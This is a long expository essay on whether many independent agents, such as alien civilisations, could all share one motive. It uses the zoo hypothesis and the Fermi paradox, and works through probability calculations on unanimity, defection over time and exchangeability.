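# Whether a whole civilisation or population of minds can share one motive

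## What it means for a population to share a motive

Uniformity of motive means that every member of a population has the same motive on a given matter. Astronomers use the phrase when they discuss why nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, because several well-known explanations work only if all of them want to hide, or all want to stay at home. A similar assumption comes up in the debate over whether the observable world is a computer simulation, and in predictions about what artificial minds will want. The standard reply is usually that many independent agents will not all behave alike unless something strong makes them.

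"Population" here means whatever set of agents a claim is about, whether the members of one civilisation, a collection of civilisations, or a collection of artificial minds. A motive is what an agent wants or aims at, not what it does. An exception is a member, subgroup or period that departs from the supposed common behaviour.

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that technological civilisations are common and the absence of any sign of them. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) estimates that rocky planets in the Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, so if technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did on Earth, the average civilisation has a head start of some 2.5 billion years on ours.

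In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have set Earth aside as a kind of wilderness area or zoo. He had in mind how humans create nature reserves and deliberately leave some peoples alone. In a perfect zoo, he wrote, the animals never interact with their keepers and do not know that the keepers exist (quoted in IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis*). Ball called the idea "psychologically unpleasant" (quoted in Felton 2023, also titled *The Zoo Hypothesis*). He also accepted that future observations could refute the hypothesis but never confirm it.

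The zoo hypothesis, that aliens are deliberately leaving us alone, is a good running example because it sounds like a story about one agent with one plan, even though the aliens may be thousands of civilisations. It is not obvious what all of them would need to have in common for the hypothesis to be true.

### Motive, behaviour and outcome

People can behave alike while wanting different things. Nobody lights a cigarette on an ordinary flight, though many passengers would like one. People who share a motive can also act differently. Two doctors may both want a patient to recover, yet one operates while the other waits. Similarly, two civilisations might both want life on Earth to flourish, yet one keeps its distance while the other risks revealing itself by deflecting an approaching asteroid.

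Different motives and behaviour can lead to the same outcome. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, listed ten possible answers to the question of where everybody is. In several of them, the extraterrestrials want and do quite different things, but people on Earth notice nothing.

| Situation in Ball's list | What the others want | What they do | What Earth notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive civilisations that do not know about Earth | Perhaps to know whether anyone is here | Nothing that could reach Earth | Nothing |
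| Advanced civilisations that would like to talk | Contact | Fail to attract attention | Nothing |
| Advanced civilisations that do not care | Nothing that Earth has | Ignore it | Nothing |
| Advanced civilisations that find Earth interesting | Knowledge | Study it discreetly | Nothing |

Civilisations that are indifferent to us and civilisations that study us discreetly both refrain from contact, but for unrelated reasons. Others want contact and fail to make it. Ball applied the name "zoo hypothesis" only to discreet study. He thought the truth was most likely a mixture, such as one civilisation studying Earth and another too primitive to know about it. If he was right, no single motive explains the silence.

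Even complete agreement in motive and behaviour would not guarantee silence, because the zoo's keepers could reveal themselves by accident. *Aliens on Earth* (2012) argues that a zoo needs efficient control over trespassers among the aliens and over accidental disclosures.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, calls uniformity of motive the zoo hypothesis's "most basic assumption", but strictly the hypothesis needs less. The sky stays silent if every civilisation refrains from contact, whatever it wants, and a power able to police the Galaxy could bring that about. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, comes close to granting this. He concludes that if one galactic culture does maintain the zoo, somebody most likely imposed that culture, perhaps against the wishes of the rest, as in the smoking ban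 but on a larger scale. Motives would still matter in such a Galaxy, because any civilisation that obeys unwillingly might make contact as soon as the policing lapses.

### What each member wants and what the group does

A population can be unanimous and still not act on its shared wish. The simplest theory of group attitudes is that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account, and the same formula can be applied to group intentions. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that such agreement is not enough. In her example, every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but they all keep quiet for fear of the response. The department as a body has taken no position and presumably won't act on the view its members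 share.

Gilbert holds in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when and only when they are jointly committed to intend it "as a body". Matching private wishes are not enough, and a group can act without them. For example, a government can sign a treaty that half its citizens dislike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most philosophers in this debate accept some version of the idea that each individual keeps a mind of their own even when several people share an intention. A joint decision may therefore bind people who still disagree with it.

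The silence of the sky could therefore be a joint act or many separate ones. An entry on shared agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) gives the example of someone who has recently met with a lot of rudeness and may come to suspect a concerted effort, when the slights could just as well be an unlucky coincidence, coming from different people. Ball's zoo is a concerted effort, at least when several civilisations run it, while a thousand civilisations that each happen to find Earth dull would be a coincidence. A concerted effort requires communication, a way to reach agreement and some means of keeping members to it, whereas a coincidence requires none of these but also has nothing to keep it going.

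### How many members, and at which level

"All", "almost all" and "typically" are easy to swap in conversation, but they make different claims. "All" allows no exceptions. "Almost all" allows a small share of exceptions. "Typically" describes the usual member and can be true while a third of the population does something else. The summative account of group belief does not distinguish "all" from "most". That is harmless when exceptions matter little, as in a philosophy department, but not when a single exception could be dangerous, as in a zoo.

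The larger a population is, the more exceptions "almost all" allows. Crawford works through an optimistic case of the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying rates, fractions and lifetimes. If one new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every year and each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist at any moment, but roughly ten billion have existed over the Galaxy's history. Even if 99.9 per cent of those ten billion always left other planets alone, there would have been ten million exceptions.

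The same figures show that the relevant population depends on the fact being explained. To explain why radio telescopes detect nothing this year, we count only the civilisations whose signals would be arriving now. To explain why nobody has ever taken over Earth, we might have to count every civilisation that has arisen since the planet formed, about 4.5 billion on Crawford's optimistic assumptions.

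The population said to share a motive may also be the individuals within a civilisation, a group of civilisations, or the successive stages of one civilisation's history. The plain form of the zoo hypothesis covers all three.

- **Individuals and factions.** One group with a transmitter could contact Earth while its government forbids it. Poachers get into the nature reserves that served as Ball's model.
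- **Civilisations.** Crawford remarks that technological beings will have their own agency and that some subset of them may positively want to be found. Forgan adds that social norms need policing, especially norms between civilisations that evolved separately.
- **Stages of history.** A group of civilisations that starts out with great respect for its treaties on contact may discard them later, Forgan suggests, as new members change its make-up or hardship changes its way of life.

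Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. Every government on Earth might renounce messages to the stars while an amateur sends one, and a civilisation whose citizens all want silence this century may want contact in the next. The astrophysicist Michael Hart made this point about change over time in 1975. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the mistake of applying an explanation that could plausibly fit one culture to every culture of every species.

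Whether exceptions matter depends on how the separate actions add up. A surprise party for forty guests fails if one of them talks, but a city's demand for electricity falls at night even though thousands of people are still at work with the lights on. The zoo hypothesis is like the party, because a single message or spacecraft would, as Forgan puts it, utterly break the ban on contact. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) likewise treats one discordant civilisation as sufficient. The more modest claim that civilisations rarely travel far could explain why colonies do not crowd the Galaxy, and a few hundred enthusiastic travellers would hardly affect that explanation.

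A rule-breaker matters only if it can make a difference, and one on the far side of the Galaxy may never come near Earth. According to Forgan's 2011 paper, a policy of non-contact could hold either if only one civilisation lies within contact range or if a universal treaty forbids interference. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues along the lines of the first case. If Earth lies within one civilisation's zone of control, some objections to the zoo hypothesis are weaker. Ball leaned the same way in 1973 when he wrote that only the most technologically advanced civilisations need concern us, because they will be "in some sense, in control of the universe". The requirement of a shared motive is much easier to meet with a single civilisation, but that civilisation would still have factions and would have to stay consistent for a very long time.

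### Independence, common drivers and goals

Independence is the condition that one member's choice gives no information about another's. For two civilisations A and B it can be written as

P(A refrains | B refrains) = P(A refrains),

which means that learning of B's restraint leaves the estimate for A where it was. Independence is easy to confuse with isolation. Two civilisations that have never exchanged a signal may still resemble each other because the same kind of process shaped both, and then the conduct of one is evidence about the other.

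A common driver is a single cause that acts on all members of a population and makes them behave alike. The candidates are natural selection, collective choice, contact backed by enforcement, reason and, for artificial minds, the shared methods engineers use to make them. Some of these would change motives, as upbringing does, and others would change only behaviour, as police mostly do. A cause can also act on every member without being strong enough to make them all behave alike. For example, every human being feels hunger, but some people go on hunger strike.

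It also matters whether the members share a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Suppose Earth has three keepers who all avoid contact with humanity. The first values the natural development of life for its own sake. The second wants knowledge and hopes to observe humanity's development. Ball's 1985 paper cites the view of Kuiper and Morris that complete contact with a superior civilisation would abort that development, which would be reason enough for this keeper to stay hidden. The third cares only about its own safety and sees no gain in advertising itself. The three share non-contact as an instrumental goal, although they have no final goal in common.

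Agreement on means is therefore easier to reach than agreement on ends. It is probably also less stable, since an agent has reason to drop a means once it finds a better one. After a million years of watching, the researcher might decide that an experiment would teach it more. Earth's situation would then fit the "Petri-dish Hypothesis" on Ball's list instead of the zoo hypothesis.

### The argument against a shared motive

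The objection to explanations like Ball's fits into three premises:

1. The explanation works only if the population contains no exceptions.
2. The agents in the population are many and independent.
3. No common driver is strong enough to make them all behave alike.

If all three premises are true, the explanation is probably false. It could still be true, because independent agents could all make the same choice by luck. How unlikely that is depends on how many agents there are and how strongly each leans towards the choice. The premises also overlap, since fully independent agents have no effective common driver. It is better to treat independence as the starting assumption about agents that arose separately, and the premise about drivers as the claim that nothing overturns that assumption.

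Anyone defending the zoo hypothesis has to deny that there are many relevant agents, that they lack a common driver, or that the explanation needs unanimity. Placing Earth inside a single civilisation's territory denies the first, and positing a universal treaty with effective policing denies the second. Denying the third looks hopeless for the zoo hypothesis, because one message would be enough to end the silence, but it is a good reply for explanations that only have to account for rarity. Crawford accepts the objection. He sees no reason to assume that multiple civilisations would all keep the same rules, and he infers that technological civilisations have probably always been rare.

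## The silence of the sky and the demand for no exceptions

The inference from "nobody is here" to "civilisations are rare" is about fifty years old. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Michael Hart appears to have been the first to publish it. His argument includes the objection to a shared motive.

### Hart's argument from Fact A

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, begins with the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he calls Fact A. Fact A concerns Earth, not radio signals, and it allows for visitors who came and left. Hart argues that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it. Because they are not here, he concludes that they do not exist.

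Hart thought this basically correct but incomplete, because something else might account for Fact A. He sorted the rival explanations into four classes, which he meant to cover every plausible alternative:

1. Physical: some difficulty makes space travel infeasible.
2. Sociological: extraterrestrials have chosen not to come, for lack of interest, motivation or organisation, or for political reasons.
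3. Temporal: they are able and willing but have not had time to get here.
4. They have visited Earth, though nobody observes them here now.

Hart answered the physical and temporal explanations with arithmetic. At a tenth of the speed of light, a one-way trip to Sirius takes 88 years. A crew could manage that through suspended animation, long lifespans or raising children on board. A ship powered by nuclear fusion would start with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considered modest. If colonists went to the hundred nearest stars and their colonies did the same, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly double that with pauses between voyages. Lack of time could therefore be the explanation only if the first spacefaring species appeared when the Galaxy was about 10 billion years old and humanity, the second, followed within two million years,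 or about 1/5,000 of that age. Hart thought such a coincidence highly unlikely.

Hart looked for a weakness common to all sociological explanations, because anyone can invent another one. Perhaps advanced civilisations prefer spiritual contemplation, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep Earth as a zoo, as Ball proposed. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC because they cared only for contemplation. Their descendants might have become more interested in space travel by 599,000 BC, or in any later millennium. Even if their society never changed, its habits would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A sociological explanation works only if it holds for every race in the Galaxy, whatever its biology or politics, at every stage of its history after it becomes able to travel between the stars. Hart found that implausible and rejected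 the whole class.

Hart added that his objection would stand even if social scientists had an accepted theory of what *most* advanced civilisations do. If visitors came 50 million years ago, we would still need to explain why no others have come to stay since, and a mechanism that works half the time, "or even 90%" of the time, is not enough. For the explanation to work, every civilisation that had the opportunity to colonise Earth must have declined it. A mechanism that stopped 90% of the 10,000 civilisations Hart later mentions would still leave 1,000. He says that one or two civilisations may have destroyed themselves in a nuclear war, but hardly all of them.

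Hart also complained that nobody had suggested a way to test the zoo hypothesis or its rivals. This objection is weaker, because an untested hypothesis may still be true. Hart's own claim that extraterrestrials would have colonised the Galaxy is also a claim about behaviour, based on evidence from one species.

### Non-exclusivity, and "soft" and "hard" solutions

Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, widened the discussion from Earth to the whole Galaxy, where, by reasonable calculations, spacefaring species or their machines should be everywhere. One of his working principles was non-exclusivity, which a lecturer's summary of the paper, also titled *The 'Great Silence'*, describes as the idea that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Hart had rejected sociological explanations outright, but Brin's principle allows one that includes such a mechanism.

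According to the summary, the "deadly probes" hypothesis is consistent with all the facts and all of Brin's principles. If one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and sends out self-replicating machines that destroy other civilisations soon after they discover radio, the probes will silence the remaining 9,999 whatever their motives. This explanation depends on a rare exception, which would undermine the contemplation story. Humanity's survival so far doesn't count much against it, since our broadcasts have reached only the nearer stars.

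Wright and colleagues reply that by the time such machines had crossed the Galaxy, colonies on the far side would have had millions of years to improve their defences. They add that machines able to adapt fast enough to win anyway would themselves amount to an intelligent civilisation spread across the Galaxy, and we would again have to explain why nobody sees it. This is a good reply, but it is less effective against probes that attack young civilisations before they have any colonies, as the summary describes them, although those probes would still have to stay hidden from us.

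Brin also raises a more benign possibility. In a closing passage quoted by Science Frontiers, he suggests that some long-lived elder culture might have taught later species a tradition of respect for life's hidden potential. The silence would then be like that of a nursery, where the adults speak softly. Crawford takes this to have been Brin's preferred explanation. It at least provides a mechanism for conformity, though abandoning a tradition is much easier than escaping a fleet of killer machines.

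In another of the paper's scenarios, waves of settlers exploit planets, abandon them and die out behind an expanding frontier. Brin suggested that Earth might be the first "nursery" world to recover. The lecturer objects that this breaks Brin's own rule, presumably because it makes Earth a special case.

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi’s Paradox*, made non-exclusivity part of the paradox itself. On his account, the size and age of the Galaxy and the absence of detected civilisations do not produce a contradiction on their own. They do so only with five further assumptions:

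- naive realism, that the world is roughly as it appears, so that there really are no traces of extraterrestrials;
- naturalism, which he treats as a standard assumption of scientific research;
- Copernicanism, that nothing is special about Earth or its observers;
- gradualism, that the present is the key to the past;
- non-exclusivity.

Ćirković defines non-exclusivity as a principle of causal parsimony, by which we should prefer explanations that involve fewer local causes. Nuclear war would explain the silence only if it happened in every civilisation, which would require many independent local causes to have the same result. He calls such a solution exclusive, or "soft". A "hard" solution is non-exclusive and relies on a small number of independent causes. His example is a gamma-ray burst, an enormous explosion of radiation. It could cause mass extinction over a large part of the Galaxy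 and so set back the evolution of technological societies there, regardless of anyone's motives.

Brin's version, as the summary gives it, is the claim that things in the world vary unless something stops them. Ćirković's is advice about which hypotheses to prefer when we have a choice, so a soft solution could still be true. A soft solution can also become a hard one if somebody finds a common cause. For example, if some unavoidable discovery in physics destroyed every society that made it, universal self-destruction would have one cause instead of thousands.

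Hard solutions can have exceptions too. A burst that sterilises a large part of the Galaxy leaves the rest unharmed, and a civilisation that has already spread widely would survive it. Wright and colleagues mention models in which bursts were frequent enough in the young Galaxy to keep interrupting life's development, so that advanced civilisations have become possible only recently. This could explain the silence, but the explanation would depend as much on when the bursts happened as on how far they reached.

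In his 2018 book *The Great Silence*, Ćirković kept non-exclusivity among his requirements for a solution, along with realism, Copernicanism and gradualism. Critics of the book have argued that no plausible solution meets all of them, so he should revise his standards. They say the zoo hypothesis violates realism and non-exclusivity, deadly probes violate gradualism, and the idea that some early step towards intelligent life is extremely improbable violates Copernicanism.

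If the critics are right, failing non-exclusivity isn't enough to dismiss a hypothesis, because every rival fails somewhere too. But if we give up non-exclusivity without naming a common driver, we have to accept a separate coincidence for every civilisation that ever existed, whereas giving up Copernicanism means accepting only one odd thing about Earth.

### The monocultural fallacy

What Wright and colleagues call the monocultural fallacy restates Hart's reply to sociological explanations, a reply they considered the most underappreciated part of his paper. By 2014 the list of explanations had grown to include aliens wrecking their climate, refusing to admit immature species to an interstellar club, transcending technology or losing themselves in computer simulations. Like the contemplative life of Hart's Vegans, any of these might be true of some civilisation.

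The 2014 paper also argues that cultures within a single species can differ in what they do. Before the fifteenth century, European culture as a whole had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, yet subcultures within Europe did so twice. A species spread over many stars should be more varied still, because a single culture depends on coordination, which becomes impossible once messages take a substantial part of a lifetime to arrive. Wright and colleagues therefore expect a "supercivilisation", a large set of distinct cultures that resemble each other only because of their common origin. They accept that faster-than-light travel would undo this argument, since one government could then run the Galaxy.

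They also set out what defenders of one popular explanation would have to supply. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that civilisations that grow fast collapse before they can fill the Galaxy. Defenders of this explanation need a plausible mechanism for the collapse, and a reason why it would prevent colonisation as well as growth at home, because a civilisation with a stable population could still launch ships. They also have to show that the mechanism would operate in every species and in all of its colonies, for all time.

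The fallacy is to infer "all of them do it" from "one of them might". The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims uniformity. They could meet it with a good account of a common driver.

Shkurko (2024) reaches much the same verdict in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*. He divides explanations of the silence into those about motives, capacities and the consequences of what civilisations do, and he considers the ones about motives the least plausible. In human experience, motives vary irreducibly, and people with similar motives still act differently because their circumstances differ. He regards diversity as one of the few things we can reasonably assume about extraterrestrials.

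### What an exception would have to do

Hart assumed that a civilisation wanting to colonise would reach Earth, and that we could not miss its arrival. He saw "no real chance" that settlers would overlook the Sun, because if one nearby colony ignored it, another would come within a few thousand years. Each of these claims is open to doubt. Robert Freitas objected in 1985 that the Fermi paradox is not a formal contradiction, because it assumes that aliens would launch probes, that the probes would be in the solar system today and that we would have noticed them.

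Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, tested the assumption about reaching Earth with a model that deliberately makes no claims about motives. Settled systems launch ships of limited range, and only a fraction *f* of systems are suitable for settlement. The stars also move, so a colony with no suitable neighbour can wait for one to drift into range. The average wait is

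T = 1 / (*f* ρ *v* π *d*²),

where ρ is the density of stars, *v* their typical speed relative to each other and *d* the range of a ship. With the paper's values for the Sun's neighbourhood (0.0023 stars per cubic light year and 30 kilometres per second), a range of ten light years and one system in ten suitable, the wait comes to about 140,000 years. This is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy. The model therefore supports Hart up to a point, because the Galaxy fills easily even when ships are slow and good planets scarce.

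The later course of settlement is less favourable to him. If settlements die out after a time, the Galaxy reaches a balance between new colonies and dead ones, and for some values of the model's parameters some suitable systems are empty. Chance clusters of suitable systems also stay inhabited for long periods while large regions around them remain unsettled. Earth could lie in one of these gaps. Or somebody could have settled here so long ago that geological change has erased the obvious traces, leaving at most chemical and isotopic anomalies in the rocks. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that Fact A does not show that humans are alone.

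The model does not show that Earth *is* in a gap, and it treats every settlement as a copy of the original, which no real population would be. But it allows Fact A to be explained without Hart's requirement that no civilisation anywhere had ever wanted to settle. It is enough that no settlers have arrived within the period for which evidence would survive, and that could be true even if the galaxy were full of civilisations eager to settle.

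An exception may also need other people's cooperation. Shkurko points out that if a single individual can perform an action, the variety of motives practically guarantees that someone will. One enthusiast is not enough when the action takes the efforts of a large part of society, and projects that outlast a lifetime also need people to keep wanting the same thing for centuries. There could therefore be far fewer effective exceptions than dissenters. This helps explain why starships might be uncommon, but it gives less support to the zoo hypothesis, since a radio message presumably takes far fewer people than a colony does.

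A stray message breaks the silence only if somebody on Earth notices it. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a calculation that radio searches so far resemble looking for dolphins in a small pool's worth of seawater. We could easily have missed a few messages, so under the zoo hypothesis, the civilisations hiding from us may need only enough discipline to escape the searches made so far. The demand for no exceptions is strongest for colonisation of Earth, which Crawford thinks we could not have missed, and much weaker for radio.

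Exceptions may be the easiest members of a population to detect. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) proposes that the first confirmed extraterrestrial civilisation will probably be an atypically "loud" one, perhaps in a brief, unstable or terminal phase. He concedes that this is unproven. If he is right, a silent sky is mainly evidence that loud civilisations are rare, distant or brief, and it reveals little about what most civilisations are like.

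### If there are only a few civilisations

One response to Hart is to suppose that only a few civilisations have arisen, since three can share a habit by luck but ten thousand cannot. Wright and colleagues answer that this concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare, because the sociological explanation is then plausible only if there have been few spacefaring species.

That is fair if we take Hart's conclusion broadly. Wright and colleagues state it as the view that we are alone, or at least that civilisations are so rare that none has been inclined to travel widely. Hart also allowed that our descendants might meet a few civilisations that never chose to travel between the stars. But he claimed that Fact A is strong evidence that we are the first civilisation in the Galaxy, and someone who argues that three civilisations exist but stayed at home does not accept that. The difference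 also matters in practice, because Hart inferred that an extensive search for radio messages would probably be a waste of time and money.

As Crawford's optimistic case illustrates, the civilisations must also be few over the whole history of the Galaxy and not just at present.

The *grabby aliens* proposal needs neither many civilisations nor a shared reluctance to travel. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) describes it as a universe in which civilisations emerge rarely but often colonise their surroundings quickly once they do. Most regions are then full, but we see an empty one because a species like ours could only have arisen where the colonists had not yet reached. The paper notes a tension with the cosmological principle, roughly the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere.

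The same paper mentions a universal technological ceiling as another possibility, and *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) bases a deliberately mundane answer on such limits, which would restrict both a civilisation's detectable activities and its motives for exploring. A ceiling would be a hard solution, since the laws of physics are the same for everyone, but it would have to be very low. Wright and colleagues calculate that ships no faster than our own interplanetary probes could populate the Galaxy in at most a billion years if each colony launched one every 10,000 years. The limit would therefore have to be on something like how long a crew or a machine can keep working, rather than on speed, since a voyage at the speed of our probes would take a hundred thousand years.

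### Whether anyone has to expand

People who argue against uniform restraint can end up assuming uniform ambition. Scharf (2019), in *Galactic Extremism*, endorses the warning about monocultures and identifies a second potential fallacy, the idea that a technological species that survives long enough must expand because it cannot contain its growth. Human history offers little support for this idea. Genghis Khan built the largest land empire ever, and overcrowding does not seem to have been his motive. Wright and colleagues also doubt that colony ships could ever carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet.

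Scharf suspects that interstellar expansion, if it happens, comes from existential threats or extremism. If Darwinian selection operates everywhere, every species will vary, and some members may be more ruthless and more devoted to an idea than the rest. This makes exceptions likely, but it would be strange to predict the state of the Galaxy from its fanatics, because we know even less about them than about its typical inhabitants.

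Even Hart made the mistake he attributed to believers in contemplative aliens, which was to treat part of a population as if it were the whole. He wrote that extraterrestrials would have colonised the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) objects that this "we" includes the explorers and colonisers but leaves out the people they colonised.

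The damage to his argument is limited, because he needs only one lineage to keep expanding. The calculation by Wright and colleagues has every colony launching ships, but a looser condition would do. Settlement can go on spreading even if many colonies lose interest, as long as colonies found on average more than one lasting successor each. The argument for an occupied galaxy can therefore tolerate many exceptions, while an argument for a deliberately untouched one can tolerate very few.

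### The zoo hypothesis since 2024

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?*, reviewed the proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox and concluded that only two remain. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us.

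A paper quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) defends the zoo hypothesis only as the best option for anyone who wants a populated galaxy. It accepts the objection that every civilisation would have to follow the zoo's rules, and adds that those rules might have had to hold for billions of years. It credits the novelist Olaf Stapledon with seeing the problem first, in a line from *Star Maker* about different races having "different policies for the galaxy". It also casts doubt on whether hiding is feasible, since inhabited planets, waste heat and space debris would all be hard to conceal.

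Centauri Dreams cites Brin's argument that even a local zoo, run only by civilisations near Earth, would need almost galaxy-wide agreement to last. Stars orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so Earth's nearest neighbours change over time. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch consider a single early civilisation that imposes its rules on all later ones, so that the policy depends on power instead of agreement. They take this idea from Ronald Bracewell, and it resembles the galactic club in Forgan's models.

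They also consider Amri Wandel's proposal that the period of hiding could be shorter. If extraterrestrials care only about technological societies, they need to hide for a few thousand years at most, and perhaps only a few hundred. That would make consistency much easier to believe in. However, it doesn't explain why no passing settlers took Earth during the preceding billions of years, when it had life but no technology. Wandel's suggestion would fit better with a settlement model like that of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, in which Earth might have gone unvisited for a long time.

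Even sympathisers had doubts. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) is partial to the zoo hypothesis but finds Jim Benford's objections to it telling, and concludes that if the hypothesis is the best solution available, intelligent neighbours are very unlikely. Crawford now also thinks that the monocultural fallacy defeats the zoo hypothesis in a crowded galaxy.

Crawford has nevertheless proposed a way to investigate it, which partly answers Hart's complaint about testing. Any spacefaring civilisation produces debris, and starlight pushes the finest specks out into interstellar space. Even a perfectly enforced quarantine might not stop grains a thousandth of a millimetre across from drifting into the solar system and settling on the Moon. Searching lunar soil for exotic alloys could therefore help to estimate how many such civilisations there have been, even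 if they are hiding from us. Crawford also suggests looking for planets with rich biospheres and no sign of technology. A large number of these might be a sign of hidden civilisations, but it could equally mean that complex life seldom leads to technology.

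## How likely unanimity is, with and without a common driver

Hart found it implausible that every civilisation in the Galaxy would make the same choice throughout its history. The likelihood of this depends on how many civilisations there are, how long they last and, above all, whether anything connects their choices. The calculation is short, and most of the disagreement is about one of its inputs.

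### Independent agents

Suppose that each member of a population conforms with probability p, where conforming might mean never contacting Earth, and that the members choose independently. Two members both conform with probability p × p, and all N of them conform with probability

p^N.

If each member independently has a 99% chance of conforming, a population of 100 has a 37% chance of unanimity, and a population of 1,000 has about a 0.004% chance. For a 50% chance of unanimity among the 10,000 civilisations that Hart mentioned, each would need a 99.993% chance of conforming, or about one exception in 14,000, which is much stricter than "almost always" usually implies.

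Real members would not all have the same p. If they are independent and we hold the average fixed, differences in p make unanimity less likely. For example, if 99 members conform with probability 0.999 and one conforms with probability 0.5, the chance of unanimity is 45%. If all 100 conformed with the average probability, about 0.994, it would be 55%.

### Adding time

The members also have to keep conforming. If each one defects at a rate of λ per year, however long it has conformed already, the chance that nobody defects in T years is

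exp(−λNT).

If 100 agents each defect once in ten million years on average, λNT over a million years is 10, and the chance that none of them defects is e^−10, or about 0.005%. For even odds, each agent would have to average about 144 million years between defections. At a given defection rate, the risk depends only on the number of agents multiplied by the time, so 100 civilisations run the same risk in a million years as a million civilisations do in a century. Wandel's suggestion of a short period of hiding therefore helps the zoo hypothesis a lot. If the 100 agents in the first example had to hide for only 3,000 years, they would have a 97% chance of success.

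Some human evidence on whether N people can keep quiet for T years comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which used three exposed secrets to estimate how often conspirators leak. Its lowest estimate, about four leaks per million people per year, came from PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, which it treats as a secret that 30,000 people kept for six years. At that rate, a secret has at most a 5% risk of exposure if 1,257 people keep it for ten years or 125 people keep it for a century. Both limits are about 12,500 person-years.

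Grimes counted the agency's whole staff as conspirators, which makes people look more discreet than they probably are. He admits that using only exposed conspiracies may bias the estimate the other way, because successfully kept secrets are missing from the data. The figures show how quickly the maximum size of a conspiracy shrinks as the period of secrecy gets longer, but they can't be used to estimate how discreet a civilisation would be.

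The original paper also contained an error. In its model of a one-off conspiracy, the probability of failure rose to a peak and then fell as the conspirators died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one in which the probability never falls. The probability that a galactic ban on contact has failed never falls either, because later compliance cannot undo an earlier message.

The constant rate λ is a strong assumption. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the same model, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that next year's risk does not depend on how many years have passed. A civilisation's habits may settle over a million years of silence, in which case its risk of defecting would fall with age and long silences would be more likely than the formula implies. The risk could also rise if the reasons for the policy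 are gradually forgotten.

### When nobody knows the rate

These calculations treat p and λ as known, and for extraterrestrials nobody knows either. Suppose instead that all members share the same p but every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked through this case in 1928, in a paper available in English as Alvarez-Melis and Broderick's *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"* (2015). The chance that all N members conform is then

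1/(N + 1).

For 100 members, the chance of unanimity is about 1%. The average value of p is one half, but if we *knew* that p was one half, the chance would be less than one in 10^30.

Someone who thinks conformity is common could use a distribution that favours high values of p, such as Beta(9,1), which has an average of 0.9 and puts most of its weight near 1. This gives unanimity among N members a probability of 9/(N + 9), or 8.3% for 100 members. If p were known to be exactly 0.9, the probability for 100 members would be 0.0027%, about 3,000 times lower.

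Almost all of the difference comes from the possibility that p is very close to 1. Unanimity among 100 members is nearly impossible if p is around 0.9, so if it happens, p is probably higher. Under Beta(9,1), our best estimate of p after seeing 100 members conform is 99.1%.

Uncertainty about λ has a similar effect. In the example of 100 agents and a million years, if the agents share an unknown λ that follows an exponential distribution with the same average as before, the chance that nobody defects rises from 0.005% to 9%.

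If civilisations share an unknown probability p of refraining from contact, their choices are also not independent in our estimates, even if they have never heard of each other. When every value of p is equally likely, we start by giving civilisation B a one in two chance of refraining. If we learn that civilisation A refrained, we should raise B's chance to two in three, because A's choice is evidence that p is higher. The simple p^N calculation is therefore persuasive partly because it assumes we know p.

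### Exchangeability

De Finetti's more general result concerns what he called random phenomena and mathematicians now call exchangeable ones. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering its members leaves all the probabilities the same. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable, even if we suspect the coin is biased. De Finetti's counterexamples included the days on which the man across the street shaves and a marksman's successive shots, since the marksman improves with practice and then tires.

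For civilisations, exchangeability means we consider "A makes contact and B does not" as likely as the reverse, and likewise for larger groups. This assumption is reasonable as long as we know nothing that distinguishes the civilisations. The assumption fails in Bracewell's scenario, in which the first civilisation imposes its rules on the rest, because it then matters which came first.

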